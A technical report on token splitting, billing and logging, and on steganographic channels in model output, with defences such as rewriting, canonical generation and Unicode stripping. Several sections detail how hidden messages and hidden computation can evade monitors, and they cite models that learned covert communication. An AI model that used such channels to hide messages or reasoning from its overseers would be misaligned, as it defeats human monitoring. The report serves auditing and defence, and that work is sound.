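The abstract gives only the figures for Qwen, the best of the three models. The percentages also make the models look more robust than they are, because a model can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. On ARC-Challenge, whose science questions mostly have four options, OLMo fell from 77.0% to 32.4% when the text was split into single characters. It kept 42% of its score, but guessing would have gotten about 25% of the questions right, so it had lost most of its ability to answer them.

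Finer splits generally did more damage. But some tasks became easier, as Zheng and colleagues showed with Llama-3.1-8B:

| Task | Canonical split | Other split |
|---|---|---|
| Counting a letter in a string | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Finding words to fit an acronym | 49.7% | 57.4% |
| Choosing the right description of a program | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers | 36.5% | 70.2% |

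For the first three tasks, the researchers split the text into single characters. For arithmetic, they grouped digits in threes from the right, as in 1,000,000. Llama's tokenizer groups them from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. The model was trained on the canonical split, but a different split is sometimes more useful.

The models seem to mistake unusual splits for misspellings. Zheng and colleagues split words in unusual ways and asked Llama-3.1-8B to repeat them. The chat model succeeded 92.0% of the time, and the base model, which had only learned to continue text, succeeded 90.8% of the time. But both were near chance (55.8% and 48.2%) when they had to tell a misspelled word from one that was only split unusually.

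Base models imitated the supposed errors and wrote words such as "Yoou" and "haviin", while chat models answered in normal spelling. To find out why, the researchers trained a small base model on instructions and answers. When markers separated the instruction from the answer, 79% of the words in its output were common English words, compared with 7% without the markers. The model apparently has to learn that its answer is a separate turn, which need not copy the style of the question.

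The way a prompt is split into tokens can also change which problems a model solves. According to *Generating output diversity from prompt re-tokenization*, changing the split makes easy problems slightly harder, but lets models solve some problems they never got right with the usual split, no matter how many answers the researchers sampled.

Most of this evidence comes from English. Ghosh and Jyothi tested three chat models in 27 languages on six benchmarks and found these average drops, relative to each model's normal score:

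| Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

In the English tests by Zheng and colleagues, which used different benchmarks, the same Llama model lost only 12.3% with random splits. Ghosh and Jyothi call Qwen the most robust of their three models, but this is true only for single characters.

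Llama's scores in German, French and Portuguese fell considerably as the splits became finer, while its English scores were comparatively stable. Languages that the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces tended to be more sensitive. The position of the cuts must matter, not only the extra length they add, because most of the gap remained when Ghosh and Jyothi used only splits within 5% of the canonical length.

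Their main analysis leaves out nine languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Armenian, because Qwen's tokenizer already splits text in those languages almost into single characters. That leaves few other ways to split the text, which also limits how much information the choice of split could carry.

The two studies disagree about whether models handle unusual token splits better when they write a free answer or when they pick an option. Zheng and colleagues found that models did better with free answers, and suggested that a model benefits from reading its own normally split output. Ghosh and Jyothi found free answers more sensitive, but only two of their benchmarks used free answers, and one of those was mathematics. An auditor should therefore test the application's own languages and tasks instead of relying on an average.

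Safety training can also transfer poorly to text that is split into tokens in unusual ways. An application that accepts token IDs from outside should therefore decode them to text and tokenize that text again before passing the result to a model.

### How often models write unusual splits

Developers usually train models only on canonical sequences, so a model that imitated its training data perfectly would never produce non-canonical ones. Real models give non-canonical sequences a small probability, and *FragToken* (2026) notes that nothing normally enforces the merge rules when a model chooses the next token.

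Geh and colleagues generated text without a prompt from Gemma-2B, Llama 2 7B and the small model Mamba-130M. Longer outputs were less likely to be canonical throughout. Most of the exceptions were computer code or text in languages other than English, but some were correct English. For example, Gemma is more likely to write " tongueless" as "tongue" and "less" (51.8%), a split that follows the word's meaning, than as the canonical "tong", "uel" and "ess" (47.4%).

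Longer outputs are less likely to be canonical because, with BPE and Unigram tokenizers, a non-canonical sequence stays non-canonical whatever tokens the model adds. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*. If each new token had a 0.1% chance of making the sequence non-canonical, 12% of 128-token outputs and 63% of 1,000-token outputs would be non-canonical. An audit report must therefore state whether its rate is per token or per output.

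Chatzi and colleagues looked for the effect in commercial models, where users can be charged different amounts for the same text. They asked models to translate short Wikipedia texts, correct their typing errors or rephrase them, sending each prompt 100 times. Then they searched for answers with exactly the same text but different numbers of tokens. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B gave the same German translation of a sentence about a Brazilian river twice, once in 26 tokens and once in 28, because it split "südöstlichen" and "Brasilien" differently. At a fixed price per token, the 28-token version would cost 7.7% more.

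For German, the differences reached about 15%. They occurred in models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as in open models. With GPT-5 mini, at least 7% of the Turkish and Swahili prompts produced identical answers with different token counts. The researchers found no such pair from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but a few of its outputs were non-canonical, so a larger sample might contain one.

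The share of outputs in non-canonical form varies widely by language. It was 0.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.7% for Qwen2.5-7B when they rephrased English texts, 3.5% and 8.6% when they translated into French, and 27.6% and 44.4% when they translated into Turkish. The study covers only languages in Latin script, because in most other scripts a token often holds no more than one character.

Non-canonical splits also tend to recur. In longer German translations by GPT-4o mini, Chatzi and colleagues looked at words that the model had written in a non-canonical split and then used again. The model kept the same split every time in 88% of these cases, changed to the canonical one in 10%, and used both in 2%.

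*Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression*, a forum post from August 2026, reports preliminary experiments in which one non-canonical token raised the odds that the next word would also be non-canonical by a factor of 1.9 to 3.2. In Olmo-7B, the factor fell from 2.6 for the first two words to 1.35 after thirty to sixty words. If 1% of words were non-canonical to begin with, a factor of 3.2 would raise that to about 3%.

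In another of the post's experiments, half the words in the prompt were split unusually, and the models wrote non-canonical tokens 8 to 17 times as often as with a normal prompt. Zheng and colleagues observed that models answer in canonical tokens even after an unusually split prompt. These findings can both be true, because a rate close to zero is still low after a 17-fold increase. The post adds that other random disturbances of the context may have similar effects, so the models may be reacting to a strange prompt in general rather than copying its splits.

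Commenters on *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression* disagreed about whether larger models produce non-canonical tokens less often. A programmer reported that 0 to 5% of tokens were non-canonical, depending on the context, with almost none in answers to English prompts. Within each model family, larger models had lower rates. An author of the post had seen no such decline, but the programmer pointed out that the author had counted whole outputs rather than individual tokens.

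The same programmer found that an ordinary request can change how a model splits a word into tokens. When asked to write "key" immediately followed by "board", Llama-3.2-1B produced "keyboard" eight times, always as two tokens instead of the single canonical token.

### What a text-only log loses

Most applications store conversations as text, and encoding that text again can produce different tokens from the ones the model wrote. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes "Hel" and "lo" as two tokens. The log contains "Hello", and encoding it later produces a single token that the model never wrote. *No More Retokenization Drift*, from the vLLM project, which develops a widely used program for running language models, gives an example in which the number of tokens stays the same. The model writes "H" and "AVING", but encoding the stored text produces "HAV"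 and "ING".

Engineers noticed this because it disrupts reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and a training program uses its score to adjust the probabilities of the tokens the model chose. If the program rebuilds those tokens from text, it may get different ones and adjust the wrong probabilities. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* therefore recommends never re-encoding text that was decoded from tokens.

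An auditor who works from text has a similar problem. Probes, like those in the study of role confusion, read a model's activations token by token. If re-encoding the text produces different tokens, running the model on them gives activations that never occurred in the original conversation. The auditor also can't tell from a text-only log whether the provider billed the right number of tokens.

The stored text may differ from what the model wrote. When an agent calls a tool, such as a search program, the software often converts the call into a data structure and later writes it out again. LMSYS describes how this can add spaces after commas and colons. According to vLLM, some software also corrects formatting errors, so the model's mistakes don't appear in the log. Some chat templates, which turn a list of messages into a prompt, drop the model's earlier reasoning when a new user message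 arrives. An auditor who compares old and new token numbers will find all of these differences and has to separate them from those that leave the text unchanged.

The remedy is to store the token IDs when the model produces them. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM returns the token IDs for the prompt and the answer if the request sets "return_token_ids". The auditor can then decode and re-encode each output and count the mismatches by language and type of text. Spaces and English contractions may cause a few false alarms, because some pre-tokenizers treat them differently when more text follows.

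If a provider reveals only the number of tokens, the auditor can subtract any hidden reasoning tokens and compare the result with the length of the canonical tokenization. A difference indicates a non-canonical output, but matching numbers don't rule one out. In an example from Geh and colleagues, the canonical tokenization of "Hypnopaturist" is "Hyp", "nop", "atu" and "rist", but the model strongly preferred "Hyp", "no", "patu" and "rist", which is also four tokens.

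Existing checks may be designed to ignore these cases. LMSYS's training software compares its stored tokens with a fresh encoding of the conversation, but accepts any difference that decodes to the same text. This is sensible for finding software faults, but an auditor of hidden channels needs a list of those differences.

Keeping the original tokens also has a drawback. If an agent's software passes them from one step to the next, any information in how the text was split is passed on too. Re-encoding the text between steps would erase that information, but it would also give the model a slightly different history from the one it produced. An application can still keep the original tokens in the log while giving the next model only the re-encoded text.

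### Do models hide anything in their splits?

The evidence so far shows that models write the same text in different tokens and that the way a text is split affects how a model responds to it. The August 2026 post says models could possibly use this to carry hidden information, but that there is no known evidence that they exploit their own splits for hidden computation. It adds that small models tend to become unstable as non-canonical tokens accumulate, which would make a long message difficult.

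The programmer in the comments built a small model to show that hidden computation is possible in principle. It adds numbers of up to three digits, padded with zeros and written backwards, so 57 + 68 = 125 becomes 750 + 860 = 521. The model is too small to compute a three-digit answer in one step, but it can write the digits 5, 2 and 1 one at a time. The tokenizer then encodes the stored text "521" as a single token, so someone who examines the re-encoded text would conclude that the model had added the numbers in one step.

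The demonstration hides the number of steps, but it does not hide a message, because the answer is visible. The programmer trained the model directly to write single digits, so the experiment does not show that a model would learn to do this by itself. Existing models with awkward number tokens do not seem to have learned it, which the programmer regards as evidence that models would not. A planned follow-up was to test whether a model would learn the behaviour if it were trained under a monitor that receives only canonical tokens.

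The patterns in real models can arise even if the unusual splits mean nothing. A model that has split a German word in an unusual way once will probably copy that split from its own context, just as it copies a spelling. Unusual splits are also most common in languages that models handle less well.

A better test would give a model a secret, such as one of two colours, and ask it to copy a fixed text. If a classifier could tell the colour from the token IDs but not from the text, the way the text was split into tokens would carry information about the secret. That information might still be an accidental trace of the prompt. Evidence of communication would require a second model that could use the information when given the original tokens, but not when given the re-encoded text.

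A sender who can pass on only text has the opposite problem, called segmentation ambiguity. The receiver cannot tell which tokens the sender's model generated, so a message hidden in the choice of words can become unreadable.

### Allowing only canonical tokens

Chatzi and colleagues propose a method called canonical generation, which prevents a model from writing unusual splits in the first place. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary. The method sets the probability to zero for every entry that would make the output non-canonical and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1:

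new probability of t = old probability of t / Z, if the output followed by t is canonical; otherwise 0

Z is the sum of the permitted tokens' original probabilities. No later token can make a non-canonical beginning canonical, so checking every step is enough to keep the whole output canonical.

Suppose that a model with the five-rule tokenizer has written "ca" and gives the next token these probabilities:

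| Next token | Old probability | Canonical? | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 0.6 | Yes: "can" is ca, n | 0.67 |
| f | 0.3 | Yes: "caf" is ca, f | 0.33 |
| fé | 0.1 | No: "café" is one token | 0 |

If the model chooses f, it still cannot finish the word "café", because ca, f and é would also be non-canonical. It can only write something else, such as "cafe" without the accent. To write "café", it would have had to start with token 260. The method can therefore prevent a model from writing the word it was about to write, and Chatzi and colleagues attribute the slightly lower quality they measured to this kind of restriction.

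Checking the whole vocabulary at every step would be slow, so the method adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and ranks the tokens by the result. The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which ensures that the highest-ranked permitted token is a correct random draw from the new probabilities. The program goes down the ranking and stops at the first permitted token. On average, this takes fewer than 1/Z checks. In the example, Z is 0.9, so the average is below 1.12. With BPE, each check needs only the previous token and the new one.

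Chatzi and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, canonical generation brings the model's distribution of token sequences closer to that of its training data. The proof does not cover the distribution of texts, which is what users care about, so the team measured answer quality too.

They compared the two methods only on outputs that had become non-canonical under normal generation, and let the model continue from the first such token in both ways. These are some of the results, with quality on a scale from 0 to 1:

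| Task and model | Outputs affected | Quality, normal | Quality, canonical | Seconds per token, normal | Seconds per token, canonical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into German, Llama-3.1-8B | 6.1% | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| Translation into Turkish, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.4% | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| Mathematics in Swahili, Llama-3.1-8B | 32.7% | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| Spell checking in German, Llama-3.1-8B | 10.4% | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.019 | 0.023 |
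| Spell checking in Portuguese, Llama-3.1-8B | 11.9% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.020 | 0.022 |

In most of the study's comparisons, quality was the same or up to 0.02 lower, and the time per token changed by about 10% or less. The main exception is spell checking in Portuguese, where Llama's score fell by 0.09, more than the margins of error can explain, and Qwen's fell from 0.80 to 0.76. Chatzi and colleagues do not discuss this result, but one possible cause is that a model correcting a typo may begin a word with a piece that does not fit the canonical split of the correct spelling, as with "ca" and "café".

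The average loss over all outputs is much smaller, because the method changes nothing until the model would have chosen a non-canonical token. For Portuguese spell checking with Llama, 11.9% of outputs are affected and the loss on those is 0.09, so the average over all outputs is about 0.01. Users who receive the affected outputs still see the full loss, so a developer should measure both the overall average and the loss on affected outputs.

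Both models in these tests have 7 to 8 billion parameters. None of the tasks involved programming, where Geh and colleagues found many of the unusual splits, so a developer of a coding agent would have to test the method separately.

Canonical generation lets a reader recover the token numbers from an exact copy of the output text, if the log also identifies the tokenizer and its settings. It also makes identical answers cost the same. But only whoever runs the model can use this method, because it changes how the model chooses each token. A customer with a text-only API can re-encode the finished answer before giving it to another model, but this does not change the tokens the first model had as context while generating the answer.

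## Measuring what a hidden message can carry and what removes it

Re-encoding a text erases any information carried by its token splits but leaves the characters unchanged. A message can still be hidden in the text itself, through invisible characters, the choice among likely next tokens, or the choice between synonyms. These methods differ in how much they can carry, who can notice them, and how easily an edit destroys the message.

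### Invisible characters hold a lot and are easy to find

A sender who chooses freely among n symbols conveys log₂ n bits with each one. For three invisible alphabets, this gives:

| Alphabet | Symbols | Ideal bits per character | UTF-8 bytes per character | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two zero-width characters | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Printable tag characters | 95 | 6.6 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Variation selectors | 256 | 8 | 3 or 4 | 2.0 |

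A 67-bit message therefore needs 67 zero-width characters, 11 tag characters or 9 variation selectors. These figures assume that every symbol is equally likely, as in an encrypted message. English text hidden at one tag character per letter uses only part of the capacity, because some letters are far more common than others.

A paragraph can hold thousands of these characters and look the same on screen, so the length of the hidden message has no natural limit. But software can find the characters regardless of what they encode, and deleting them removes the whole message.

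### How a choice of words can carry bits

A separate program normally draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. Suppose that after "I saw" the model gives "him" a probability of 0.6, "no" 0.2, "nobody" 0.1 and "nothing" 0.1. The program assigns each word a share of the range from 0 to 1, draws a random number, and writes the word whose share contains it.

Steganography replaces the random number with one taken from an encrypted message. Well-encrypted data looks random, so each word still appears with the probability the model assigned it, and the text stays fluent. A receiver with the same model, prompt and secret key can calculate the same shares. The receiver can then use the word in the text to find which part of the range the number fell in, which reveals some of the number's digits.

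The average number of bits that such a choice can carry is its entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p = 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 2 × 0.1 × 3.32 = 1.57 bits

A choice between two words with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 carries only 0.08 bits, so predictable text makes a poor carrier.

Cruder codes ignore the exact probabilities. Nozaki and Murawaki (2022), in *Addressing Segmentation Ambiguity in Neural Linguistic Steganography*, used one that keeps a few likely candidates and gives each an equal share of the possible bit patterns. The least likely of these candidates therefore appears as often as the most likely, which makes the text easier to distinguish from human writing. A trained classifier did so with 88.2% accuracy for their English texts, compared with 82.8% for ordinary output from the same model.

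Researchers measure such deviations with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities S of texts with hidden messages with the probabilities T of ordinary texts:

D = Σ S(x) ln(S(x) / T(x))

If D is zero, the two kinds of text have identical probabilities and no statistical test can separate them. Researchers call a scheme provably secure if it meets this standard or if telling the texts apart would require breaking the encryption. The proof covers the mathematical scheme, but a program may not implement that scheme exactly. *Optimal Single-History Tokenization Disambiguation for Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography* (Jiang, 2026) reports that other researchers detected two such schemes because rounding had removed the rarest tokens.

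A sender can hide a message in a finished text by swapping synonyms, without access to the model's probabilities. The sender and receiver agree in advance, for example, that "begin" means 0 and "start" means 1. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) compared this method with a token-choice code on the same 67-token answer about debugging software. The answer carried 67 bits in the ranks of its tokens but only 2 bits in its synonyms.

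The larger figure comes from a code designed to put one bit in each token. Schemes that use the full probabilities can carry more. The smaller figure depends on the words in the answer. Of 160 answers, 52 had no word that the synonym code could use, and the others held between one and four bits.

| Carrier | Measured or ideal capacity | What a reader sees | What destroys the message |
|---|---|---|---|
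| Invisible characters | 1 to 8 bits per added character | Usually nothing | Deleting those characters |
| Choice of next token | Roughly 1 to 3.6 bits per token | Fluent text, or odd wording if the code is crude | Rewording, or splitting the text into the wrong tokens |
| Choice of synonym | 1 to 4 bits per answer in the test by Dimgba and Williams | Ordinary words | Replacing the chosen words |

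### Why the receiver may read "nobody"

The receiver of a token-choice message gets text and has to recover the sender's tokens from it. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (Yan and Murawaki, 2025) gives the example of a sender whose model writes "no" and then "body". The receiver's tokenizer turns the resulting text, "nobody", into a single token.

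The receiver now decodes one choice where the sender made two, because the vocabulary allows the same text to be split in more than one way. Every later probability depends on the tokens before it, so the receiver also calculates the wrong shares for the rest of the text. An error-correcting code, which adds spare bits to repair a few damaged ones, helps little because a single wrong split can garble everything after it.

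Such splits are rare per token but common per text. Yan and Murawaki generated 1,000 texts for each model and length, and counted how many came back from the tokenizer with different tokens:

| Length in tokens | Llama 2 7B, English | Swallow 7B, Japanese | Qwen2.5 7B, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 17.7% | 9.6% | 18.1% |
| 400 | 53.0% | 34.2% | 66.4% |

Fewer than 0.6% of the tokens differed in any of these tests. Part of the Llama figure comes from how the tokenizer was set to handle special tokens that the model wrote into its text, rather than from how English words split.

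Messages of 128 bits failed about 10%, 5% and 7% of the time with the three models. Nozaki and Murawaki had found failure rates of 6.25% in Japanese, 3.89% in Russian and 1.18% in English with older models and 64-bit messages. The receiver may not notice a failure. When Jiang tested 1,800 messages without a fix, 88 were lost, and in 48 of those cases the receiver got wrong bits and no error.

### What the fixes cost

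In the example after "I saw", the ambiguity comes from "no", because "nobody" and "nothing" both begin with it. Nozaki and Murawaki remove any candidate that begins another candidate, so the receiver, reading from left to right, always finds exactly one match. In their tests, this ended all decoding failures and reduced capacity from 2.47 to 2.28 bits per token in Japanese, from 2.52 to 2.41 in Russian and from 2.70 to 2.59 in English.

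But "no" can then never appear at that point, although the model gave it a probability of 0.2. The remaining words share that probability, which gives a divergence of ln(1 / 0.8) = 0.22 for this one choice. The divergence adds up across tokens, so a long text becomes easy to recognize. Jiang measured a divergence of up to 1.48 per token for this method. In 2023, Yan, Yang and Song reduced the divergence by keeping the set of non-overlapping candidates with the highest total probability, but this also removes words that the model would have used.

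SyncPool, the method in *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2024), keeps every word at its original probability. It puts "no", "nobody" and "nothing" into one group. The message determines only whether the output is "him" or a word from the group, and random numbers from the shared key determine which word in the group is used. The receiver has the same key and can repeat that selection, so no split is ambiguous.

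The loss of capacity depends on how many candidates fall into one group. With 256 candidates, SyncPool reduced capacity from 3.99 to 3.05 bits per token in Chinese, but from 1.81 to 0.39 in English. Jiang traced the loss in English mainly to the token for a single space. Most English word tokens begin with a space, so once that token is a candidate, nearly all words end up in the same group.

Yan and Murawaki instead remove only the candidates that would make the text so far retokenize differently. Canonical generation, the method from the previous section for keeping a model's output in its normal splits, uses the same rule. This rule barely reduces capacity, and Jiang measured a small divergence of 0.002 to 0.005 per token in English and Japanese and up to 0.042 in Chinese.

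If a provider used canonical generation for all its output, ordinary text would follow the same rule as text carrying a hidden message, and the remaining divergence between them would disappear. Canonical generation would let an auditor recover the tokens from the text, but it would also let a covert receiver do the same.

*A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that preserves the original probabilities and avoids most of SyncPool's loss of capacity. It keeps the longer candidates open until the following text shows which one the sender meant. With 128 candidates in English, it carried 2.66 bits per token, compared with 0.95 for SyncPool and 2.82 with no disambiguation. It takes more computing time, because the model has to run about 2.4 times for each token.

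Jiang's own method, from November 2026, needs one run per token. It is called coin projection because the shared key decides in advance, as if by tossing a coin, whether a word stops at "no" or continues. In the example, "no" has half of its group's total probability of 0.4, so the coin is fair:

- If the word stops, the message chooses between "him" (0.6) and "no" (0.4), which carries 0.97 bits.
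- If the word continues, the message chooses between "him" (0.6), "nobody" (0.2) and "nothing" (0.2), which carries 1.37 bits.

Averaged over both outcomes, every word keeps its original probability. "No", for instance, appears with a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The methods compare as follows for this one choice:

| Method | Average bits | Original probabilities kept? |
|---|---|---|
| No fix | 1.57, but the message may be lost | Yes |
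| Removing "no" | 1.06 | No |
| SyncPool | 0.97 | Yes |
| Coin projection | 1.17 | Yes |

The missing 0.4 bits are the entropy of the decision whether to stop at "no". Jiang proved that this loss is unavoidable for any scheme that never fails, keeps the original probabilities for every possible model, and follows only one token sequence. Feng and colleagues' method can exceed the limit because it runs the model on several sequences.

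In real text the loss is smaller, between 7.2% and 9.0% of the entropy in all three languages that Jiang tested. With the full vocabulary, the measured capacities in bits per token were:

| Model and language | No fix | SyncPool | Coin projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, English | 3.22 | 0.50 | 2.67 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, Chinese | 3.78 | 1.74 | 3.57 |
| llm-jp-3-3.7b, Japanese | 3.61 | 1.34 | 3.59 |

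The methods produced texts that differed in predictability, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Coin projection used 88 to 94% of the entropy of its own texts, and SyncPool used 13 to 43%. In English, the extra calculation took 28 milliseconds per token, more than the 17.8 milliseconds needed to run the small model.

By late 2026, segmentation ambiguity was therefore no longer a serious obstacle to a careful sender. The schemes still require both sides to run the same model and get exactly the same numerical results. Yan and Murawaki also note that their guarantee holds only if nobody changes the text in transit.

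### Testing detection and rewriting together

A defender can use that weakness by rewriting a model's answers before anyone receives them. Dimgba and Williams built StegoGuard-LM to test this defence from end to end. A detector flags suspicious-looking answers, a second program changes them, and a receiver who knows the code tries to read the hidden message.

They generated 160 answers with two 7-billion-parameter models and hid messages in them in each of the three ways. A message counted as valid only if the receiver could read it when no defence was applied. All three kinds of message were valid in 104 of the answers, and the main results come from these.

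A scanner looks for invisible characters, and a fixed rule deletes any that it finds. For the other two carriers, the detector mainly measures how probable the words are according to two small language models. One of these models, Gemma-2-2B, also rewrites suspicious answers, with instructions to change the wording but keep the meaning and useful details. Dimgba and Williams compared treating every answer with two detector settings, one balanced between missed messages and false alarms and one meant to limit false alarms to about 1%:

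| Outcome, out of 104 | Every answer treated | Balanced detector | Cautious detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-rank messages destroyed | 104 | 104 | 51 |
| Synonym messages destroyed | 103 | 72 | 1 |
| Invisible-character messages destroyed | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| Answers without a message changed | 104 | 35 | 1 |

The cautious detector caught exactly half of all messages but missed 103 of the 104 synonym messages. Those 103 never reached the rewriter, so a better rewriter would not have helped. Deleting invisible characters left the other two kinds of message intact, so a defence needs both deletion and rewriting.

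Rewriting with some randomness worked no better. Synonym messages survived 10 of 312 such rewrites, when the new text happened to keep the relevant words. Token-rank messages never survived whole. The receiver still got some bits from the rewritten answers, but after the ordinary rewrite only 469 of the 946 bits were correct, about what guessing would give. A more robust code might preserve more, but the study did not test one.

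The results for token choice may also make detection look easier than it is. The code picked among the eight most likely tokens without regard to their exact probabilities, and some of its answers contained errors such as "schedulING" and "pro Crastination". Dimgba and Williams did not test the provably secure schemes, which do not produce such errors. A detector that relies on improbable words should find nothing in the output of those schemes. Rewriting should still destroy the message, but only if the defender rewrites text without waiting for a detector to flag it.

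In another experiment, a sender had four attempts at each of 48 answers and could switch between token ranks and synonyms after a failure. By the last attempt, the receiver read 12 messages in full, compared with 6 when the sender never changed anything. The total was only 19 bits, all from synonyms. The gain came from six answers and was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, so it is at most weak evidence that senders will switch to whichever carrier the detector misses.

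The harm to legitimate answers is harder to judge. In this experiment, the defence rewrote 16 of the 48 answers that contained no message. The rewritten answers had an average similarity to the originals of 0.96, where 1 means identical, and the lowest value was about 0.90. The average over all 48 was 0.99, but only because the other 32 were unchanged. Gemma-2-2B both rewrote the answers and measured the similarity, and nobody checked whether facts, program code or instructions had survived.

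A rewritten answer can score high on similarity and still add content. In one published example, the original answer advised graduate students on managing their time. A copy differed from it by one synonym, and the rewrite of that copy opened with a new sentence about feeling overwhelmed and added advice to take breaks. Such changes are harmless in study advice, but rewriting could also change a dose or a line of code. An operator who wants to rewrite every answer should first run the application's own tests on rewritten answers.

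### Marks that their owner wants to keep

Some hidden messages serve the people who wrote the text. For example, Li and colleagues use the invisible marks from the first check to test whether someone fine-tuned an existing model (trained it further) on an author's documents.

Each mark has 32 invisible characters. The first 20 are the cue and the other 12 are the reply. A program scatters them between the words of alternating passages. To test a model later, the owner sends it a passage with the cue and checks whether the answer contains the reply. Twelve characters from an alphabet of 121 allow about 10²⁵ replies, so a model is very unlikely to produce the right one by chance.

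To rule out that the model would respond to any such mark, the owner also draws the real mark at random from K candidates and leaves the rest unused. After the test, the owner ranks all K by how often the model gave the matching reply. With 100 candidates, the real mark would rank first at most 1% of the time if the model had not been trained on it.

In experiments with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, the method detected 96.7% of the cases in which a model had been trained on marked documents, with no false alarms. It worked with as few as 40 marked documents, or 4% of the collection. At that level, the model gave the reply for more than 28% of the documents. The marks also survived six standard procedures for cleaning training data, including those used for C4, the Pile and FineWeb.

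Li and colleagues assume that nobody removes the marks on purpose. The marks consist entirely of characters in Unicode's Control and Format categories, so a rule that deletes all such characters would erase them. A developer who adds this rule to block hidden instructions would also destroy an author's evidence, perhaps without knowing it existed.

The models in the experiment wrote invisible characters because they had memorized them from documents, so finding such characters in a model's output does not by itself show that anyone is sending a message.

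### A planted message or the model's own?

All the capacities above assume a deliberate sender who controls more than the prompt. Dimgba and Williams describe two such senders. One intercepts the model's answer and replaces it with a version made with a copy of the model. The other takes over the program that draws the tokens, without changing the model's weights. In both cases the model only supplies probabilities, and a person or program hides the message. The evidence that this works is strong, since several research groups have encoded and recovered thousands of messages.

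A model acting alone cannot use the provably secure schemes directly, because it sets the probabilities but does not make the random draw. To send a particular word, it has to make that word more likely, which changes the probabilities that those schemes preserve. The figure of about three bits per token is therefore not an estimate of what a model could hide by itself. An agent that can run code might get around this limitation by having a program do the encoding.

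The evidence that models hide messages is much thinner and comes from experiments designed to detect this behavior. Dimgba and Williams cite Mathew and colleagues (2025), who found that reinforcement learning led models to develop hidden communication that paraphrasing did not consistently stop. They also cite Rippin and colleagues (2026), who found that agents with tools can build sophisticated steganographic systems. These results concern what models can learn or build, and do not show that a model in ordinary use has hidden a message without being trained or told to. The tests of StegoGuard-LM did not cover this question.

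To detect whether someone has taken over the drawing of tokens, an operator can log the random numbers and replay a sample of answers. A planted message would make the program choose different tokens from the ones those numbers should produce. Replay would not expose a model that hides a message through its own probabilities, because it would reproduce the same text. To detect that, an auditor can adapt the previous section's test, which uses a secret, and look for the secret in the wording of the answer before and after rewriting.

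## Choosing an input canonicalization rule and measuring its cost

In StegoGuard-LM's tests, deleting invisible characters destroyed every message hidden in them. The same deletion works on model input and takes only a few lines of code. Choosing which characters to delete is harder, because Persian spelling, many emoji and some source code depend on characters that attackers also use. A rule that closes the hidden channel completely will therefore change what some honest users wrote.

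### Reject, strip, escape or log

An application that finds a suspicious character can reject the whole text, delete the character, replace it with something visible, or log it and pass the text on.

Refusal suits short, narrow-purpose strings such as account names or tool names. In ordinary messages it would block legitimate text, because the flag of England emoji contains tag characters. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* explains how customers can block prompts containing these characters with Bedrock Guardrails, and advises them to check for false alarms on their normal traffic first. This setting can only block or flag text, so customers who want to clean it need their own code.

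Deletion lets the conversation continue, but the user does not learn that the text changed, and the evidence disappears unless the application keeps a copy.

Escaping replaces an invisible character with a visible label. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends it for program code and database queries that a model writes. But if an application escapes input by writing out the code point of every tag character, the model receives the hidden sentence in a simple visible code and may decode it. Replacing the characters with a note such as "12 invisible characters removed" avoids this.

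Logging alone leaves the hidden text in place, but it is a good way to test a rule because the log shows which legitimate messages the rule would change. *Unvalidated Trust* also recommends logging alongside deletion. The application records every code point it drops or replaces, and raises an alert if the raw text contained control or format characters that the cleaned text lacks.

### One string through each step

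Suppose a user pastes text that looks like "pay café 10²", followed by an emoji of a woman with a laptop. The text has 20 code points. The "a" in "pay" is Cyrillic and has a zero-width space after it. The "é" is an e and a combining accent. The emoji is made up of a woman, a zero-width joiner and a laptop, and two tag characters after it spell "hi".

| Step | What changes | Code points left |
|---|---|---|
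| Delete tag characters outside flag emoji | The hidden "hi" disappears | 18 |
| Delete zero-width spaces | "pay" becomes an unbroken word | 17 |
| Replace look-alikes in Latin words | The Cyrillic "а" becomes Latin | 17 |
| Apply NFC | The e and its accent become one code point | 16 |

The result looks the same as the original, but stricter rules would visibly change it. Using NFKC instead of NFC would turn 10² into 102, and deleting the joiner would split the emoji into a woman and a laptop.

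Deletion comes before normalization because an invisible character can stop NFC from combining a letter with its accent. If a zero-width space separates an e from its accent, NFC leaves them uncombined, and deleting the space afterwards produces text that is no longer in NFC. Look-alike replacement also comes before NFC. A Cyrillic "а" with an acute accent has no single code point, but a Latin "a" with one does, so NFC can combine the letter and accent only after the replacement.

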